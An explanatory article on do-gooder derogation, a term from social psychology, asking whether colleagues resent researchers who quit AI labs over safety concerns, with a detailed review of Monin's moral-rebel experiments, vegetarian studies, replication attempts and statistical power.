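# Do-gooder derogation of researchers who leave AI labs on principle

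## What is do-gooder derogation, and why might it affect people who quit AI labs?

Do-gooder derogation is putting someone down because their morally motivated conduct seems to reflect badly on one's own. The psychologists Benoît Monin and Julia Minson developed the idea to explain why people who do something admirable are often mocked for it, often by people who could have done the same thing. In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2011), they studied it in meat-eaters' opinions of vegetarians.

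The idea may apply to the AI industry because, since 2023, several researchers have resigned from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and spoken publicly about the technology's dangers when they left. Each left behind colleagues who do similar work and haven't quit. If the psychology carries over, some of those colleagues would probably resent the person who left, and their resentment would depend less on whether the warning is correct than on what it implies about those who stayed.

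Suppose seven people from an office go out for burgers and one of them orders a salad, explaining that she thinks it's wrong to kill animals for food. She says nothing about anyone else's lunch, but one colleague makes a crack about rabbit food and another says afterwards that she's a bit preachy. Those comments are do-gooder derogation. Psychologists would call her a moral rebel, meaning someone who refuses on principle to do what others in the same position have done. The other six suspect that she looks down on them, which is called anticipated moral reproach. Their suspicion may be wrong. Monin (2007) reported in *Holier than me?* that meat-eaters expected vegetarians to judge them more harshly than vegetarians actually did.

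The term is easy to misuse because its definition includes a motive, and an outsider who hears the insult has to guess whether the speaker felt judged. A cattle farmer who makes fun of vegetarians may be worried about beef prices. Someone else may have thought hard about animal ethics and concluded that vegetarians are wrong. Neither is engaging in do-gooder derogation, even if they use exactly the same words as someone who felt judged.

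In his 2007 review, Monin used the term for one particular defence, treating the good person as a well-meaning fool, and listed it beside suspicion of the person's motives and plain dislike. By 2011, he and Minson were using it for putting down morally motivated people in general. The broader sense is more useful for resignations because a critic can mix these defences freely. A former colleague might decide that the leaver wanted attention, or that the leaver meant well but has no idea how the industry works. The colleague might also accept that the leaver was sincere and brave, and still dislike them.

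### Who has left, and what they gave as the reason

Lichtenberg (2026) discusses several of the best-known departures together in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. The list below includes them and one later case.

- Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023: Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, left so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI.
- Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024: Leike, the head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (2024).
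- Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026: Sharma, who worked on the company's safeguards team, warned of a world in peril and, according to Tech Brew (2026), described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".
- Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 8 September 2026: Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and were "gambling with our lives".
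- David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026: Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, argued in *The Atlantic* that the company was rushing from launch to launch without enough care, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

The list is incomplete. For instance, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, in the same week that Sharma's departure made the news. Her objection was also moral, though it wasn't about catastrophe.

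Colleagues could read much more reproach into some of these people's statements than others. Hinton's contains the least. He wanted to speak freely, which is a reason to leave an employer but needn't mean that anyone who stays is doing wrong. Leike mostly criticized the people in charge. He wrote that he had been at odds with OpenAI's leadership (Fortune, 2025), so an ordinary engineer could read the post and feel that it was about somebody else. Robinson took care to be kind, calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices.

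Coxon gave ordinary researchers no such way out. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the full thread, which ends with an appeal to researchers who still work at the labs. Coxon asked them whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or use the moment to demand different conditions. A stayer, meaning a colleague who remains at the lab after someone leaves on principle, hardly has to imagine the reproach. If anticipated moral reproach drives the resentment, Coxon's departure should have produced more of it than Hinton's or Robinson's. Robinson's courtesy may not have prevented resentment entirely, though, because in this theory resentment depends on what people expect the rebel to think of them, and they can expect contempt even from someone polite.

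### How a resignation resembles a refusal

Whether a resignation implies criticism of the people who stay depends on the reason given. Someone who leaves Anthropic to live nearer their parents implies nothing about their colleagues, but someone who leaves because they think the company is acting recklessly does, whether or not they want to. Minson and Monin's explanation is that moral claims are universal. Saying "it's wrong" applies to everyone in the speaker's position, whereas "I'd rather not" applies only to the speaker. So a principled leaver, a researcher who quits an AI lab and gives a moral objection to its conduct as the reason, has made a claim about every colleague with a similar job.

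The leaver has also shown that leaving was possible. Monin described a threat he called moral confusion, in which a good example makes people notice a choice they hadn't known they were making. A researcher can spend years at a lab without seriously considering resignation, because there is always more work and everyone else is staying. When a colleague quits, staying becomes a deliberate choice. Money is the obvious excuse for staying, but Coxon's case weakens it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested.

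Monin drew on an old finding about social comparison, that people feel more threatened by a superior person who resembles them, because they can dismiss a dissimilar one as irrelevant. AI researchers can easily dismiss a bishop who condemns AI labs, because he doesn't know what a training run is and would never have worked at a lab. Coxon would be harder for them to dismiss, having done pretraining research, the early stage in which a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data, and seen what other pretraining researchers had seen.

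Organisational psychologists also distinguish whistleblowing, in which someone reports clearly unethical acts to people who don't know about them, from moral objection, in which someone complains about less blatant problems to people who are often complicit in them (Wellman, Mayer and colleagues, 2016). Coxon did a bit of both. The thread was news to most people who saw it, because they had no idea how lab researchers talk in private. For researchers at Anthropic, it was an objection to work they were doing themselves, and do-gooder derogation should arise among people in that position.

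### Where the comparison breaks down

Some researchers who quit AI labs took part in the work before they stopped, whereas the rebels in the classic experiments refused from the start. Coxon spent three years training models at two companies. Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). It's hard to say in advance whether having taken part first makes derogation stronger or weaker.

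Having worked at the lab might make a leaver less likely to be derogated. Stayers may feel less looked down on by somebody who shares the responsibility, especially if the leaver admits to it. But Monin observed that people think critics should be blameless before they reproach anyone, and he quoted the Gospel line about the speck in a neighbour's eye and the log in one's own. A hostile colleague could easily accuse the leaver of hypocrisy for taking the salary and helping to build the technology before lecturing those who stayed.

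Having done the work might also make a critic's objections sting more, because colleagues can't say the critic doesn't understand it. A colleague who would shrug at an outsider's alarm has to explain why someone with the same evidence and job reached the opposite conclusion.

A participant in a psychology experiment who has already gone along with a dubious task can't undo it, and can do little except feel better or worse about it. Someone who stays at an AI lab can still resign, argue for a slower schedule, or sign a letter, so derogating the person who left is only one of several ways to deal with the discomfort.

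The biggest difference is probably that many stayers think they have a good moral reason to stay. Coxon himself said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes, but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology first. He called the resulting race a hubristic gamble. Even if the argument is terrible, a stayer who believes it is in a different position from a student who did what the experimenter asked, because the stayer has a defence ready, and has probably rehearsed it, while the student has none.

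If Monin is right, a stayer with a clear conscience could still resent Coxon. He argued that people resent a reproach even when they reject its moral premise. His example was the driver of a large SUV who sees nothing wrong with burning fuel but still can't stand the smugness of people in hybrids. The stayer's reasons should matter more to the other threats Monin described, feeling like a worse person and worrying about having got the question wrong.

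### Three audiences and what to expect of each

No published experiment appears to have tested do-gooder derogation on people who left AI labs, so any prediction about them extrapolates from studies of other people in other situations. The main one, *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008), found that people who had gone along with a task disliked someone who refused it on principle, while uninvolved observers preferred the person who refused. The theory's prediction for anyone who hears of a resignation therefore depends on whether they did what the leaver is now condemning.

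Researchers who stay are involved actors in the psychologists' sense, because they did what the rebel refused to do and are still doing it. The theory predicts that they will dislike the leaver. The dislike should be strongest among those whose jobs most resemble the leaver's, which for Coxon would mean other pretraining researchers more than the company's lawyers or safety staff. This is the theory's clearest prediction about AI labs, and so the easiest to disprove. Evidence against it appeared within a day, when two team leads at Anthropic publicly backed parts of Coxon's account, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

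The reactions of industry peers and commentators are harder to predict. An engineer at a rival lab does the same kind of work and might feel accused, but might also enjoy seeing a competitor blamed, at least when the leaver has criticised only one company, as Leike did. Robinson wrote mostly about OpenAI but faulted AI companies in general for a lack of care. Coxon named two companies and urged lab researchers everywhere to think again. Other peers agree with most of the warning but keep their jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. Those signatories might see Coxon as an ally who went further than they did, or they might feel that he had made their petition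 look like an easy gesture.

Other movements also have people in that position. *Mechanisms of Moral Derogation Towards Social Movement Supporters*, a University of Kent thesis, examines opponents who say they share a movement's goal, such as protecting animals, but reject what the movement asks of them, such as going vegan. The thesis treats them as a distinct group who may disparage the movement's supporters to strengthen their own position. If peers at AI companies behave similarly, they won't necessarily be friendly to a leaver whose worries they share.

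The theory makes no single prediction about commentators, because they are such a varied group. A journalist who has never worked in AI is an uninvolved observer, a person who judges the rebel without having faced the choice, and should lean towards admiration. An investor with a large stake in AI companies has plenty of reasons to attack a leaver, but protecting an investment is ordinary self-interest and can be explained without a theory of moral threat. Even a former lab employee who had the same doubts and left quietly might feel shown up by someone who quit publicly.

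Most members of the public have never trained a frontier model and can be expected to admire a researcher who quits on principle. Monin described the pleasant side of moral comparison as elevation, psychologist Jonathan Haidt's term for the warm feeling people get from witnessing unexpected goodness. People are freer to enjoy that feeling when the good deed doesn't make them look worse by comparison, and nearly everyone who saw Coxon's thread should have been in that position. Fortune (2026) reported that the thread had more than 150 million views within two days, and only a small fraction of those can have come from people who build such systems. The view count doesn't show how many viewers approved, however.

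The prediction could fail for the public in two ways. First, someone who relies on a chatbot all day may feel faintly accused when a researcher calls its makers reckless, much as the SUV driver does, though Coxon's closing appeal addressed the people who build the systems, not those who use them. Second, most people will never read a resignation letter and will hear about the researcher from someone with an opinion, possibly a grudge. Monin's theory is about people defending their own conduct, so it doesn't predict whether people with nothing to defend will adopt the resentment of those who have something to defend.

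## What did the experiments on moral rebels find?

The main evidence for do-gooder derogation comes from eight studies that Monin and various co-authors published between 2008 and 2016. The four in the 2008 paper are the most relevant to AI labs because three of them compare people who had just done something questionable with people who hadn't.

### A speech against one's own opinion

The paper starts with a standard procedure called induced compliance, in which an experimenter asks people to argue for something they don't believe, but doesn't force them. Here, the experimenter asked for a speech. People usually agree and then feel uncomfortable because they could have said no, a feeling psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, which reworks the paper's statistics, reports that 70 people took part and that the researchers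 dropped 10 who had become suspicious. That left 60 people in four groups of about 15.

Participants were either involved actors, who made the speech, or observers, who did not. Each then rated one other person, supposedly a fellow participant, who had either made the speech or refused on principle.

Observers gave the rebel an average score of 0.90 and the obedient person 0.07, on a scale where a negative score means dislike. People who had made the speech did the opposite, giving the obedient person 0.59 and the rebel −0.50. (Replication Index prints the rebel's score without the minus sign, but the test results beside it only make sense if the score was negative.)

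Each participant rated either the rebel or the obedient person, so saying that observers "preferred" the rebel means that those who rated the rebel gave higher scores than those who rated the obedient person. Psychologists usually express this gap as an effect size, d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. Observers favored the rebel with a d of 0.72, while people who had made the speech favored the obedient person with a d of 1.19. By the usual rule of thumb, anything above 0.8 is large. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 1.19 would mean that a randomly chosen rating of the obedient person would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the rebel about four times in five.

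This makes it hard to argue that people who refuse reasonable requests are simply irritating, because the observers should then have found the rebel irritating too. But each group had only 15 people, so a few unusual participants could have moved the averages a lot.

### The burglary lineup

The other three studies used a task whose problem was easier to miss than that of making a speech you knowingly disagree with. Shao (2010) describes undergraduates picking the most likely suspect in a burglary from three photographs. Reinhart (2017), in *Resenting moral rebels*, adds that two of the suspects were white and the third, a Black man named Steven Jones, had a criminal record and no alibi. Participants chose a suspect and wrote down their reasons. The task looked like a logic puzzle, and the evidence pointed to Jones.

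Then they saw a form that another participant had supposedly filled in. On some forms, the other person had also picked Jones. On others, the person had written "I refuse to make a choice here" and complained that the task was biased and offensive. Participants who had just accused Jones learned that someone else had looked at the same three photographs and seen racism. Their position is closer to that of an AI researcher who never thought of their work as reckless until a colleague quit over it.

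The observers saw the other person's form before doing the task themselves, so the two groups did the same things in a different order. In Monin's summary, quoted by Shao, once you've done the task, "the rebel makes you feel like a schmuck".

The ratings reversed again, though less convincingly. Among the 49 participants in the analysis, those who had already accused Jones rated the obedient person 0.50 and the rebel −0.67, while observers rated the obedient person 0.12 and the rebel 0.98. Neither gap was statistically significant on its own, but the interaction was, meaning that the preference for one person over the other depended on whether the participant had already done the task. The published summary says that participants in the racist task "disliked" the rebel and observers did not, which slightly overstates these results.

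Monin and colleagues ran the lineup again with 132 men and told them they were rating a white man. This time the involved actors' preference was statistically significant. They rated the obedient person 1.63 on average and the rebel 0.53. The table compares the three studies that had observers. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and psychologists usually want it below .05.

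| Study | People analysed | Involved actors preferred | Observers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 60 | the obedient person (d = 1.19, p = .02) | the rebel (d = 0.72, p = .03) |
| Lineup | 49 | the obedient person (d = 0.71, p = .10) | the rebel (d = 0.53, p = .21) |
| Lineup, men only | 117 | the obedient person (d = 0.61, p = .02) | the rebel (d = 0.27, p = .33) |

Most retellings overstate how much observers admired the rebel. The admiration was significant only in the speech study, and it shrank with each study. It is safer to conclude that people who hadn't done the task didn't hold the refusal against the rebel. If so, the public might not feel much warmth towards someone who leaves an AI lab on principle, but they have no particular reason to resent them.

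"Dislike" also needs some care, because in the men-only study even the participants who had accused Jones liked the rebel slightly on average, with a mean rating above zero. They liked the obedient man more, and they disagreed much less about him (the standard deviation was 1.15, against 2.27 for the rebel). Many of them must have liked the rebel quite a lot while others strongly disliked him. Colleagues with a similar average opinion of a researcher who left on principle could likewise include some who admire the decision and others who are angry about it.

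Another problem is that the exclusions affected only one group. The researchers excluded 13 men who picked a white suspect, which is reasonable because they hadn't done what the rebel objected to. But observers in this men-only version never did the task, so all 13 must have been involved actors. They were probably the men most likely to sympathise with the rebel, whereas similar men among the observers stayed in. This would exaggerate the difference between the groups, though it's hard to say by how much. In the earlier lineup, observers did the task after giving their ratings. Replication Index says this served no purpose, but it would have let the researchers apply the same exclusion to both groups.

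In an early account of the research, Monin reported that involved actors and observers differed most in their reactions among people who habitually compare their abilities with other people's, and among those who said that being moral was important to their sense of who they are. The second finding runs against the expectation that conscientious people will be generous towards a rebel. If it carries over to AI labs, a principled leaver might meet more resentment at a lab whose researchers see their work as a moral mission than at one where they see it as a well-paid job.

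### Expecting the rebel's dislike

The men-only study also examined why involved actors turned against the rebel. After rating the other man, participants answered questions about how he would feel about them. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether one thing affects another by way of a third. They proposed that doing the task makes people expect the rebel to reject them, and that this expectation makes them like him less. If so, the difference in liking between involved actors and observers should shrink once the analysis accounts for expected rejection. Monin and colleagues concluded that expected rejection did explain the dislike.

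The mediation analysis leaves open whether expecting rejection made participants dislike the rebel or resulted from that dislike. The researchers randomly assigned people to do the task or not, but they didn't randomly assign anyone to expect rejection. They only asked about it, after participants had said how much they liked the rebel. Someone who has just given a stranger a low score may well assume that the stranger wouldn't think much of them either.

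Another limitation, which Minson and Monin later pointed out, is that the 2008 studies measured whether participants thought the rebel would dislike them, but not whether they expected moral reproach. An engineer at Anthropic, for example, might be sure that Coxon thinks the engineer's work is wrong and equally sure that they would still get on socially.

### Writing about something you're proud of

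If involved actors resent the rebel because he threatens their good opinion of themselves, then strengthening that opinion beforehand should reduce the resentment. The last of the four studies tested this with self-affirmation, a short exercise that reinforces a person's sense of worth.

Everyone in this study did the lineup task first, so there were no observers. One group then saw the obedient person's form, and two groups saw the rebel's. Before seeing the form, one of the rebel groups spent eight minutes writing about a recent experience in which they had shown a quality or value that mattered to them and felt good about themselves. The other two groups described what they had eaten over the past two days. According to Reinhart, the liking score combined three questions about how much participants would like to work with the other person, would like them as a friend, and respected them.

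Seventy-nine people took part, and the reported statistics imply that the researchers analysed 67 of them. Participants who had written about food rated the rebel well below the obedient person (d = 0.96). Those who had written about something they were proud of rated him much higher than the food writers did (d = 1.30). Together, these effect sizes imply that they liked him at least as much as the food writers liked the obedient person.

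This is the most interesting result in the paper because the rebel was equally blunt with both groups and accused them of the same thing. People who disliked him for his tone, or because they thought he was wrong about the task, should have disliked him whether or not they had just written a flattering essay about themselves.

However, the experiment lacked a fourth group that wrote the flattering essay and then rated the obedient person. Without that group, we can't tell whether the essay would have raised the obedient person's scores too, since thinking about a proud moment may put people in a good mood and make them kinder to everybody. The effect is also somewhat suspicious because it is enormous for eight minutes of writing. Two teams have since tried to repeat work by Monin and colleagues, and neither counted its attempt as a success.

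### Meat-eaters and vegetarians

Minson and Monin acknowledged another weakness of the lineup task. Accusing a Black man of burglary on thin evidence may make people uneasy before they encounter any rebel, so they may be punishing the rebel only for reminding them of that unease. Studying how meat eaters view vegetarians avoids this problem, since most people have eaten meat since childhood and rarely think about it. Vegetarians are also real people, whereas the experimenters invented the rebel.

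In the first vegetarian study, 52 undergraduates in an introductory psychology class filled in a one-page survey. Minson and Monin excluded the five who were vegetarians. The other 47 rated the morality of various people from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3 (extremely moral), guessed how vegetarians would answer, and wrote down three words that came to mind when they thought of vegetarians.

The meat-eaters rated most vegetarians as slightly more moral than most non-vegetarians (0.53 versus 0.21), and rated themselves well above both groups (1.60). But they expected vegetarians to rate vegetarians at 2.02 and non-vegetarians at −0.87, a gap about nine times as large as the one in their own ratings.

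Of the 47 meat-eaters, 47% wrote at least one negative word about vegetarians. Nearly all the negative words criticised character, such as "preachy", "self-righteous", "arrogant" and "sadistic", and very few described vegetarians as pale or weak. Five judges who didn't know the hypothesis rated how positive or negative each word was. The more superior a participant expected vegetarians to feel to non-vegetarians, the more negative the participant's words were. The correlation was −.52, which is strong for this sort of survey, and −.41 when participants were asked how superior vegetarians would feel to them personally.

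Part of that correlation may arise because the two questions are nearly the same. A student who believes that vegetarians look down on other people will report that vegetarians feel superior. When asked for three words, that student is then likely to write "judgmental" or "conceited", which are insults but also describe the belief. "Sadistic" and "stupid" are harder to explain this way, but each appeared only once.

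Minson and Monin worried that a correlation can't show what causes what, so in their next study they varied the order of the questions. They gave a two-page questionnaire to 255 non-vegetarian undergraduates. Half the versions first asked participants how moral they thought they were and how moral vegetarians would think they were, then asked them to rate vegetarians on traits such as intelligence, kindness and cleanliness. The other versions asked the same questions but put the trait ratings first, so those participants rated vegetarians before being asked how vegetarians would judge them.

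Participants who had thought about it first rated vegetarians less favourably, averaging 3.79 on a seven-point index where higher scores are worse, against 3.62 for the others. The difference was statistically significant but small, at about a third of a standard deviation. Both averages were on the favourable side of the midpoint, so the typical participant in either group thought fairly well of vegetarians. Minson and Monin accepted this and described their finding as ambivalence more than outright hostility. They didn't ask anyone to rate meat-eaters on the same traits, so the study doesn't show whether participants thought less of vegetarians than of everybody else.

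The experiment supports the causal claim better than the mediation analysis did, because random assignment decided who thought about reproach first. The questions gave participants no new information about vegetarians and only reminded them of an opinion they already attributed to vegetarians. This matters for resignations because the reminder can come from someone other than the researcher who resigns. Even if the researcher avoids criticising former colleagues, a journalist can ask those colleagues whether they feel criticised.

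Minson and Monin also found something they hadn't predicted. At the end of the study, everyone answered questions about eating meat, such as whether killing animals for food is cruel. The group that had thought about reproach first, and had rated vegetarians less favourably, was if anything less keen to defend meat, averaging 4.92 against 5.15 for the other group. Within each group, though, people who rated vegetarians lower tended to defend meat more. Minson and Monin then surveyed another 37 people without prompting them to think about vegetarians' judgement, and their average was 4.85. One reading is that people who feel judged need to push back somehow, and that disparaging vegetarians leaves them with less need to defend eating meat.

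Minson and Monin themselves called that reading speculative, and the difference reached significance only after they adjusted for how people rated vegetarians. If the reading is right, people who personally attack a leaver haven't necessarily rejected the warning. An engineer who calls Coxon a grandstander might then be more open to a slower training schedule than if they had read the thread without criticizing him.

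Minson and Monin also measured the exaggeration that Monin had reported in 2007. They surveyed 67 people, 24 of them vegetarians. Meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate meat-eaters' morality at −1.14, but vegetarians rated it at −0.33.

### Condemning the task and refusing to do it

The lineup results could also be explained by self-presentation, without any wounded self-esteem. Participants who had accused Jones had done so on paper, so praising the rebel who called the task racist would have meant admitting to the experimenter that they had done something racist. They might have privately admired him but given him a low score to save face. Similarly, a stayer's public criticism of a former colleague may not reflect their private opinion, since their employer may be reading.

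Another possibility is anchoring, in which a first impression influences later judgements. Someone who has already worked through the lineup as an ordinary puzzle would think the rebel was overreacting when he called it offensive, and would like him less for it. On this account, participants dislike the rebel without feeling accused of anything.

Kieran O'Connor and Monin tested both possibilities in 2016, and their first experiment ruled them out. In the lineup studies, the rebel had both called the task offensive and refused to do it. Their second experiment separated these actions, since a person can condemn a task and still do it, or refuse without giving a moral reason. *Norm violators as threats and opportunities* (Levine and Marques, 2016) reports that the condemnation and the refusal both contributed to the rejection, and that the key element was the reproach people imagined coming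 from the rebel.

In another experiment, which Monin ran with Alexander Jordan, somebody refused a task without taking a moral stand. As Shao describes it, Stanford undergraduates wrote out numbers as words as fast as they could until told to stop. They then watched another person start the same chore and quit after a minute. The students rated themselves as more moral than the quitter. Monin and Jordan suggested that the students felt foolish for not having thought of quitting, and preferred to feel virtuous. In a follow-up experiment, the effect disappeared when participants had first thought about a personal quality they valued. So a refusal can make people defensive even when the refuser hasn't accused them of anything, although here they mostly responded by raising their opinion of their own morals.

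Coxon condemned the race to superintelligence and left. The employees who signed the July petition for a slower pace kept working. A researcher who leaves quietly for a university refuses without condemning anyone. If the lineup results apply to AI researchers, colleagues might resent the petitioners and the quiet leaver a little, and Coxon the most.

### What the designs have in common

The participants in these experiments were judging strangers. In the lineup studies they knew only what the rebel had written on a form, and the vegetarian surveys didn't involve any individual vegetarian. People at AI labs may have worked with the leaver for years. They know whether he was kind to new hires and whether he was always complaining, and they can ask him what he thinks of them. His answer could easily reduce their resentment, given how badly the meat-eaters overestimated vegetarians' contempt.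 But it could also increase it if he does think what they feared, because losing a friend's respect hurts more than losing a stranger's.

The tasks were also brief (picking a burglary suspect takes a few minutes), and nobody's salary, friendships or career depended on having done them. The participants had no continuing relationship with the rebel, so the studies can't show how long the dislike lasts. Dislike of a researcher who leaves an AI lab might fade within a week, or it might grow each time they appear on television.

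Finally, the researchers measured opinions, not behaviour. Participants said how much they would like to work with the rebel, but nobody had to work with him or got the chance to refuse. They didn't insult him to his face, warn anyone against hiring him or post about him. Most people who would rate a rebel slightly lower on a questionnaire would never attack him publicly.

People can also resent someone without showing it in their behaviour. On a questionnaire, they can admit to a petty feeling that they would be ashamed to show at work. Shao reports Monin's advice that managers should expect people who do the right thing to face resentment from their peers, but those peers have good reasons to hide it. The two Anthropic team leads' public support for Coxon would be stronger evidence against the theory if anyone knew how their colleagues would have scored him on the three questions about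 work, friendship and respect.

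## Did the findings hold up when others repeated them?

It isn't clear that the findings held up. The most important one came from comparing people who did the questionable task with people who only judged the rebel, and nobody outside Monin's own research group seems to have repeated that comparison. An online atlas of replications lists two attempts to repeat the 2008 paper by Monin and colleagues and codes both as failures. One repeated the self-affirmation study, which had no group that only judged the rebel, and the other is probably a duplicate entry for the same experiment.

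### Why two failures are probably one

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempts to repeat 100 studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. The group preferred to repeat the last study in each paper, which in this case was the self-affirmation study. Taylor Holubar, who was at Stanford like Monin, repeated it online with workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

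The second failure comes from *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023), which analysed 176 replications that graduate students ran for Frank's research methods course at Stanford between 2011 and 2022. Raters scored each project from 0 to 1, and the repeat of Monin's paper got 0. But Boyce and colleagues mention that the 2015 project also included four of these student replications. Holubar's was very likely one of the four, since Frank was its senior author and Holubar finished the analysis in March 2012, early in the course's history.

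FORRT's *Eleven years of student replication projects*, the atlas's page on the course, lists 138 studies that students repeated, and Monin's paper appears only once. A second student could have picked the same paper in another year, but counting one failed replication is safer than counting two.

### What happened in the repeat

Holubar's replication kept the burglary lineup and the three groups. Twenty people wrote about food and rated the obedient person, 28 wrote about food and rated the rebel, and 27 did the self-affirmation exercise and rated the rebel. The table compares the replication with the original.

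| | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | undergraduates in a lab | Mechanical Turk workers online |
| People analysed | 67 of 79 | 75 of 117 |
| Self-affirmation | 8-minute essay, median 112 words | short online question, median 29 words |
| Variation in liking explained by group | 24% | 5% |
| Preference for the obedient person over the rebel, among food writers | d = 0.96 | d = about 0.47 |

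The collaboration based its official verdict on a test of whether the three groups' averages differed at all. The differences weren't statistically significant (p = .147), so it recorded a failed replication.

The comparison closest to do-gooder derogation held up better. Participants who wrote about food rated the obedient person 0.98 on average and the rebel 0.27 (p = .097). This preference was in the same direction as the original and about half as large. Monin and colleagues' first lineup study had produced a p-value of .10 for this comparison, which they treated as support for their theory. It's a little odd to count almost the same p-value as support in 2008 and as evidence against the theory in 2015, though the stricter standard is better.

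### Monin's reply

Monin objected that Holubar had never consulted him, although they were at the same university. His main complaint, quoted in Replication Index, was that "the methods differed in important ways from the original lab study", especially because a short online question had replaced the eight-minute essay.

*Confounds in “Failed” Replications* (Bressan, 2019) points out that responses of 29 words suggest most people rushed the writing exercise. About two sentences typed for a small payment seem unlikely to do much for anyone's sense of worth. If the exercise didn't work, the replication can't show whether one that did would have made people kinder to the rebel.

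The complaint doesn't explain everything, because the preference for the obedient person also shrank by half among the people who wrote about food, who never did the self-affirmation exercise in either version. Bressan suggests that their result might be due to age. The theory concerns peers, and in the original study the other participant was supposedly a fellow student of the same age. In the repeat, the typical participant was 15 years older or younger than the supposed peer. Bressan suggests that a rebel of a different generation might be less threatening, which fits Monin's view that people feel most threatened by those who resemble them.

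Bressan has a personal interest in the argument, since the same project failed to replicate one of her own studies. She also concedes that nobody has shown that the age gap or the short essays caused the failure, and that the original finding may still be a false positive. Reinhart has put the data online as an exercise for statistics students, including the essays and the participants' years of birth. Anyone could use it to check whether people who wrote more, or who were closer in age to the rebel, responded more like the original students. The answer would only be suggestive, because people who write long essays for a survey may be friendlier in general.

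### What one failure can show

The failed replication is too imprecise to show that the original effect doesn't exist. Calculated from the reported averages and group sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the food writers' preference runs from a d of about −0.1 to about 1.05, so the result is compatible with both no dislike of rebels and dislike as strong as in the original study. It does suggest that the original figure of 0.96 was too high.

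Boyce and colleagues are similarly cautious about their whole collection, presuming that some of the original results were false positives and others weren't. Some students had too few participants, or participants who rushed through the task, and the cause of many failed replications was unclear. The students generally expected their replications to succeed, so hostility to the original work probably doesn't explain the failures.

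Their figures also suggest that the lineup study had a poor chance of replicating from the start. Replications of social psychology studies scored 0.36 on average, against 0.58 for cognitive psychology. Studies that put each participant in a single condition also averaged 0.36, as did those that relied on a single scenario. Scores were also lower when a study moved from the lab to the internet. The lineup study had all of these features, and its large original effect was the only point in its favour. Such studies may fail more often because their findings are wrong or because they are harder to repeat well. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations, and both could easily apply to the lineup study.

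### How many people a proper test needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare two groups of equal size at the usual .05 threshold, the number of people needed in each group is about 16 divided by the square of d.

Suppose that people who go along with a task really do like the rebel less, with a d of 0.5. Dividing 16 by the square of d gives the approximate number of people the study needs in each group, which here is 64. If the true d is 0.3, the approximation gives 178 and the exact calculation gives about 175, nearly three times as many.

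The next table shows what the actual studies could have detected if the true d were 0.5. The first three rows cover the people who had done the questionable thing themselves. The last two compare the food writers who rated the obedient person with those who rated the rebel.

| Study | People per group | Chance of detecting d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | about 15 | 27% |
| Lineup | about 12 | 23% |
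| Lineup, men only | about 29 | 47% |
| Self-affirmation, original | 19 and 29 | 39% |
| Self-affirmation, repeat | 20 and 28 | 39% |

Holubar thought the repeat had plenty of people. The planned sample size was based on the effect found in the original self-affirmation study. If the true effect were that large, 18 people per group would have given 95% power. But the original study was small, and small studies tend to exaggerate effects. With 12 people per group, a difference is statistically significant only if d reaches about 0.8, so a study of that size can detect a modest effect only by overestimating it. Someone who plans a replication around such an estimate will recruit too few people.

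Replication Index makes a milder version of the same mistake. It suggests that 50 people per group would give 80% power to detect a d of 0.4, but that sample size would give about 50%. Reaching 80% would take roughly 100 people per group.

Testing the full theory takes even more participants, because it predicts that people who did the task will react differently from observers. A study must therefore compare two differences, each with its own random error. If people who did the task prefer the obedient person with a d of 0.5 and observers have no preference, the study needs about 128 people in each of four groups, or just over 500 in total. Each of the three original studies with observers had less than a quarter of that number.

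### Were the original results too neat?

Replication Index criticizes the original studies for their small samples and also argues that their results are suspiciously uniform. This is one analyst's view, based on a statistical test.

When researchers run several small studies, their p-values should vary widely because chance affects each study differently. If they keep adjusting the analysis until a result falls below .05, their p-values will cluster just under that threshold. The test converts each p-value into a z-score, which measures how far the result is from what chance alone would produce. Across independent tests, z-scores should have a variance of about 1. The analyst took six comparisons from the three studies with observers and got a variance of 0.35, which is low enough to arise by chance only about 5% of the time. The post concludes that the results would be unlikely without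 some questionable research practices.

That conclusion seems too strong. Two of the six p-values were .21 and .33, and researchers determined to get everything under .05 would hardly have published those. The evidence of misconduct is also about as marginal as the evidence it attacks, since a 5% result is just what the analyst distrusts in the original paper. And the test left out the interactions, which are the theory's central prediction. Applied to the three interactions, it gives a variance of 0.34, which would happen by chance more than a quarter of the time. (Three results are too few to clear anybody, either.)

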